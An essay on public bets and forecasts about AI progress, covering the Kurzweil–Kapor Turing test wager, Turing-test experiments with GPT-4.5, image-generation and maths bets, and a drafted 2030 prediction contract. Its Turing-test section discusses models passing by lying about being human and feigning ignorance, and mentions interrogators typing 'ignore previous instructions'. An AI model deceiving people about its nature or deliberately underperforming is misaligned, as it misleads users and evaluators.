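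Kurzweil can also try more than once. He or any committee member may call for an early session if they raise the money, but the foundation needn't run more than two before the final session in 2029. With a two-out-of-three rule, three sessions would raise the perfect imitator's chance from 59% to 93%.

Some of the definitions are now outdated. Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, including external computers. This sensibly stops a foil from looking up answers or a judge from running detection software. But a strict reading might also exclude anyone who has learned a lot from a chatbot, which could be most of the candidates in 2029. The rules let the bettors, or the committee in their absence, change any provision that is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent.

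### Why GPT-4.5's success does not settle the bet

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was instructed to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56% of its games with the same instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, which shows that most interrogators were not just guessing.

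None of this counts towards the bet, because only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation can decide it, as the creator of the Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* clarified. Jones and Bergen's test was also much easier for the machine. Its typical conversation had eight messages, whereas Kurzweil and Kapor's judges will have two hours with each candidate and, if the committee allows it, can compare notes on 24 hours of conversation. Those judges may also be experts, whereas Jones and Bergen recruited students and paid online participants.

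*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing mentioned five minutes only in a forecast, though many people think he set it as a limit. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. In 2014 the organisers of a contest treated this forecast as a pass mark and announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed by fooling a third of the judges. Kurzweil could have tried to claim his money, but he said that Goostman had not passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

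Judges have not yet reliably identified the machines in longer tests. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, down from GPT-4.5's 73%, but the change of model makes it impossible to attribute the drop to the extra time. LLaMa-3.1 allows a better comparison. Among online participants, it won 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones, a drop small enough to be chance. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected Finnish judges to catch a language model through its grasp of Finnish language and culture. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games and wrong in 16, with three undecided. This small sample gives no sign that the judges could identify the model.

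A two-hour test with a skilled judge could still turn out differently. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this, and most made small talk. An expert would use the better methods from the start and could also check whether the witness remembered what it had said an hour earlier.

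In October 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the bet. That seems high to me given how often a perfect imitator could fail, unless the committee chooses a lenient rule or machines become better than people at seeming human. GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, which suggests that the second is possible. On another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), the median date was May 2029, months before Kurzweil's deadline.

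### When a better system does worse

A deeper problem with the test is that a machine has to lie to pass it. Jones called it "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. GPT-4.5's success rate fell from 73% to 36% when it had only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. Jones and Bergen expect that a language model with no instructions would fail by admitting that it is an AI. A system trained never to claim to be human would fail every time, however capable it was.

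To pass as human, a system that could translate a poem into Finnish and prove a theorem in the same minute would also have to pretend that it couldn't. Interrogators in the study were most often right when they identified the human as the one who didn't know something. GPT-4o, with the short instruction, did no better than ELIZA, which some interrogators judged to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, and they didn't expect that from an AI. So the ranking of systems in such a test can differ greatly from their ranking by ability.

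If the best systems refuse to impersonate people, that is mainly a practical obstacle for Kurzweil. He may supply the computer, and he could train a model whose weights anyone can download, such as LLaMA, to play a person. But if Kapor wins because of such refusals, his win will not be evidence that the best systems lack human-level intelligence.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng recalls that programs in the Loebner contest fooled judges partly by imitating typing errors, and he proposes a test that avoids such deception. A judge designs several days of work that someone could do remotely, with a browser and video calls. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with ongoing feedback. A computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Neither the computer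 nor the human is given the job in advance, so developers can't prepare for it specifically.

Ng's idea is much closer to what most people mean by general AI, and the office task in the 2030 prediction has a similar purpose. But for settling a bet, it leaves a lot to the judge, who could choose a call centre if sympathetic or air traffic control if hostile. Testing one job also can't show breadth, and "as well as a skilled human" needs a numerical threshold. The test would work better with several jobs drawn at random from a long list, and with enough human candidates to show how much skilled people vary.

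A judge also cannot yet rely on a machine to tell people from machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested whether nine AI models could tell if recorded speech came from a person or a machine. The models were right 45% of the time on average, while human judges were right 73% of the time. Several models called nearly everything human, and another called nearly everything a machine. Marking a document against an answer key is a different task, but bettors should still check an automatic grader against people before they rely on it.

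### Bets with a result

The best-documented settled bet began in June 2022, when Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when told to put the lipstick on the fox, it usually put it on the astronaut. Vitor thought that fixing this would be as hard as building general AI.

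Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet about AI image generation. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each of five prompts. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If the bettors disagreed about the result, the writer Gwern would decide.

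Three months later, Alexander declared victory in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat. They rejected the llama because the bell on its tail wasn't clearly a bell, and the basketball because it was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

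The same graders looked at newer models in January 2024 and judged that they had satisfied two of the five prompts. Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, was still confident that Alexander would win by 2025, but doubted how well the bet measured understanding of images. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had to predict Chen's standards as well as the technology. The community forecast was 90% that a model would satisfy him by the end of 2023, but the question resolved "no".

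On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five prompts right, each at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The first-attempt result matters because the bet's terms were generous. A model that draws each scene correctly one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries at a scene, and would win the bet about 99% of the time.

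Vitor's skepticism was wrong about these five prompts by this date, but it is less clear whether it was wrong about AI. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on pictures made from them. Alexander himself reports that 4o failed a longer prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, grants that Alexander won on the specifics but disputes that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts. The bettors could have tested for compositionality more broadly by letting a neutral person write new prompts on the last day.

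Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar offer in 2022 to people who expected general AI soon. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they bet at even odds that no more than one of several listed events would happen by 1 January 2026. The list included a score above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam set, a score above 90% on the MATH set of competition problems, a training run on hardware worth $1 billion, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also included physical tasks for robots, such as emptying a dishwasher at nearly human speed.

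Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years early. He thought he would very probably lose, and that any win would be on a technicality. He seems to have been right about both. OpenAI reported a score of almost 95% on a sample of MATH in 2024, and models reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. But the olympiad item referred to a challenge that required proofs a computer could check, and the best-known models wrote theirs in ordinary language, so Barnett could have disputed whether they qualified.

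Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky published rival forecasts on the same olympiad in 2021 and 2022. Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in sudden jumps, while Christiano expected smoother progress. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave 4% to a harder version, solving the year's hardest problem, which is normally the sixth.

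The 2025 models solved "five of six problems", according to *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* in The Week. That was enough for gold, but they missed problem six, so the first prediction came true and the harder one didn't. The result modestly favours Yudkowsky. A reader who had trusted both men equally beforehand should have moved to odds of 2:1 in his favour. Both men had thought gold unlikely. Neither was a skeptic about general AI, and they disagreed about the path that progress would take.

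In March 2025 Besiroglu, by then a founder of the AI company Mechanize, took the optimistic side of another bet, against the mathematician Daniel Litt. Litt gave him 3:1 odds that AI would not be producing top research papers by itself by March 2030, so Litt needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, sets the standard as a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, produced with at most $100,000 of computing and no detailed mathematical guidance. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt describes the standard as the level of the best few papers of 2025. The *Annals* publishes several dozen papers a year, so the two descriptions could lead to different verdicts.

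When a trader asked whether one paper would be enough, Besiroglu replied with ChatGPT's reading of the terms. Litt then explained that the AI must be able to produce such papers repeatedly, but that a single result as big as the Riemann hypothesis would be enough if the AI proved it autonomously. Another trader, who apparently hadn't noticed that Litt was the judge, told him he was wrong.

Litt is both a bettor and the judge. He has the expertise, and he has said he will lean towards Besiroglu if the situation is unclear, which offsets his interest in the result. So far he has been hard on himself. In February 2026 he wrote that he now expected to lose and had misjudged even the models that already existed, though he did not concede. Traders on Manifold gave Besiroglu a 63% chance of winning in April.

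The autumn's mathematical results have made Litt's position harder. The Riemann proof probably doesn't count as autonomous work, because Alpöge chose the approach. But Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* describes 722 manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October 2026, most of them from a single prompt each. OpenAI has withdrawn three, none of which had a computer-checked proof. One result narrows the region where the Riemann hypothesis could fail, and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said it would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal. It took more than one prompt, so Litt would need to know whether the extra prompts contained mathematical guidance.

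### What the record shows about each side

In all four cases, the person who expected less from AI has lost, conceded or expects to lose. Optimists have been wrong too. Turing's forecast for 2000 was more than 20 years early. Elon Musk's guess that AI would outsmart any single person by around the end of 2025 was wrong. The forecasters who expected Alexander to win in 2023 were too early, as was Alexander in 2022.

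A list of settled bets leaves out many of the people who were most wrong, because they never bet. Musk's failed prediction isn't among the lost bets because he ignored Marcus's offer. Skeptics decline bets too. One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer predicted that none of the listed events would happen by 2026, and that AI would not win olympiad gold even by 2030. When someone proposed a bet, he said he wasn't interested in betting money.

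Early results also favour optimists, because a bet that AI will do something by a deadline can end early only if AI does it. Suppose people made 100 such bets at the start of 2022, with a deadline at the end of 2029, and AI succeeds in half of them at an even pace over that period. By the end of 2026, optimists would have won about 31 and skeptics none, though the final result would be 50 each. This bias can't explain the results of the image bet or the olympiad forecasts, because their dates have passed, but it does apply to Litt's bet.

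These few cases were chosen because people wrote about them, so they can't give a success rate for either side, but they do show a pattern. The skeptics who did badly had named specific computer tasks with checkable results and had given AI several years to do them. The optimists who did badly had predicted something very broad or named a date that was too close. A skeptic writing a prediction for 2030 risks the same mistake as the earlier skeptics, because the prediction also names specific computer tasks and gives AI four years. That is one reason the skeptic in the example gives the optimist a 15% chance rather than 1%.

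### The complete prediction for 2030

Parts of the judging clause come from these bets. As in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, each side chooses one judge, and those two choose a third. The judges decide only whether the test followed the terms, since asking them whether a system is "really" intelligent would restart the argument that the terms are meant to end. They favor the optimist when the wording is unclear, as Litt does, because the skeptic wrote it. If records are missing, they favor the skeptic, because only the developer can supply them.

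Putting the clauses together also revealed a flaw in the earlier drafts. A skeptic could have paid to test a weak system and collected the money when it failed. In the version below, the optimist chooses a system for a final run.

> No AI system available to the public on or before 31 December 2030 will pass at least five of the six tasks below and also a seventh, secret task. The six tasks are to learn a small computer game written for the test and reach its last level within two hours at normal speed; answer a client's question from 200 pages of documents, pointing to the right passages; write a program that does what someone who can't program wanted; plan an event for 20 guests by email, meeting everyone's stated needs; teach a beginner a topic for an hour, so that the beginner passes a test they failed beforehand; and learn an office's procedures over ten working days, then handle a new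 request correctly from memory or its own notes. The secret task is another kind of work that people do on a computer. After the developer has named the version and settings, an independent group writes 50 new cases for each task and keeps them private. Two people who regularly do such work try each case, with the same tools and time limit as the system, and at most four hours of working time. The group chooses cases so that people succeed in about 90% of attempts. Five cases each in the document, program and event tasks leave out something essential, and the system succeeds only if it notices and asks. The system gets one attempt per case and passes a task with at least 42 successes. Graders do not know whether a person or a machine did the work. A system is one or more models, with their harness and tools, that a developer offers to all its customers under one name. The same system does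 every task, and nobody changes it during the test or adds anything written for the test. It may call other programs and models and write its own tools and notes. It gets only the instructions that people get, and nobody helps it, except to answer yes or no when it asks for permission to act. Each developer may enter one system a year, and that system's first complete run counts. If no system has passed by the deadline, the optimist chooses one that was public in time for a final run, to finish by 30 November 2031. If the optimist has not chosen by 31 March 2031, the judges choose. If the final run does not take place, nobody wins. On 31 January 2027 each side publishes its probability that a system will pass and lists anything else it would gain or lose from the result. The skeptic pays the optimist $3,000 that day, and the optimist keeps it if a system passes. If the final run fails, the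 optimist repays it with interest at 2% a year above US consumer price inflation, plus $1,000 adjusted for that inflation. If nobody wins, the optimist repays only the $3,000 with interest. Payment is due within 60 days of the result, or by 1 March 2032 if there is none. If the optimist dies, the optimist's estate owes the payment. A fund agreed before signing pays for the tests. Each side names a judge before signing, and the two judges choose a third. No judge may work for an AI developer or own shares in one. The judges appoint the independent group and the graders, replace any judge who dies or resigns, and receive every instruction, log and answer. They settle disputes by majority within 30 days of the last case. If the wording allows two reasonable readings, they adopt the one that favours the optimist. If they lack the records to check a case, the system fails that case. The terms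 change only if both sides agree, or if all three judges find that a term contradicts another or cannot be carried out. Either side may concede in writing at any time.

Suppose that in the final run a system easily passes four tasks and the secret one, then gets 41 undisputed successes on the document task. In one more case it answers correctly and cites a passage that supports the answer, but the graders' key lists a different passage. "The right passages" could mean the ones in the key or any that prove the point. Both readings are reasonable, so the judges accept the case, the system reaches the 42 successes it needs, and the optimist keeps the money. A difference of one case is almost no evidence about the system's ability, and the skeptic can fairly publish the full scores to show how close the result was.

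Suppose a system succeeds in 45 of the event cases, and it needs this task for its fifth pass. Its developer refuses to release the logs for four of those cases, citing security. The judges can't rule out that an employee did some of the work, so they count the four as failures. That leaves 41 successes, one too few to pass, and the optimist loses. This is harsh on an optimist who had no control over the company, so before choosing a system for the final run, the optimist should get the developer's written agreement to hand over everything.

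In the third case, a company announces in December 2030 that an internal system has done all seven tasks, and starts selling it on 10 January 2031. The best system that was public in time fails the final run. The skeptic wins because the prediction covers only systems that the public could use by the deadline. This situation is realistic, since OpenAI's October manuscripts came from an unreleased model. But the skeptic couldn't honestly cite the win as evidence that the technology didn't exist in 2030. Bettors who care more about the technology than access to it could admit any system that a developer submits to the judges by the deadline. Without the protection of testing a product that has ordinary customers, they would have to check much more carefully that nobody had built the system for the test.
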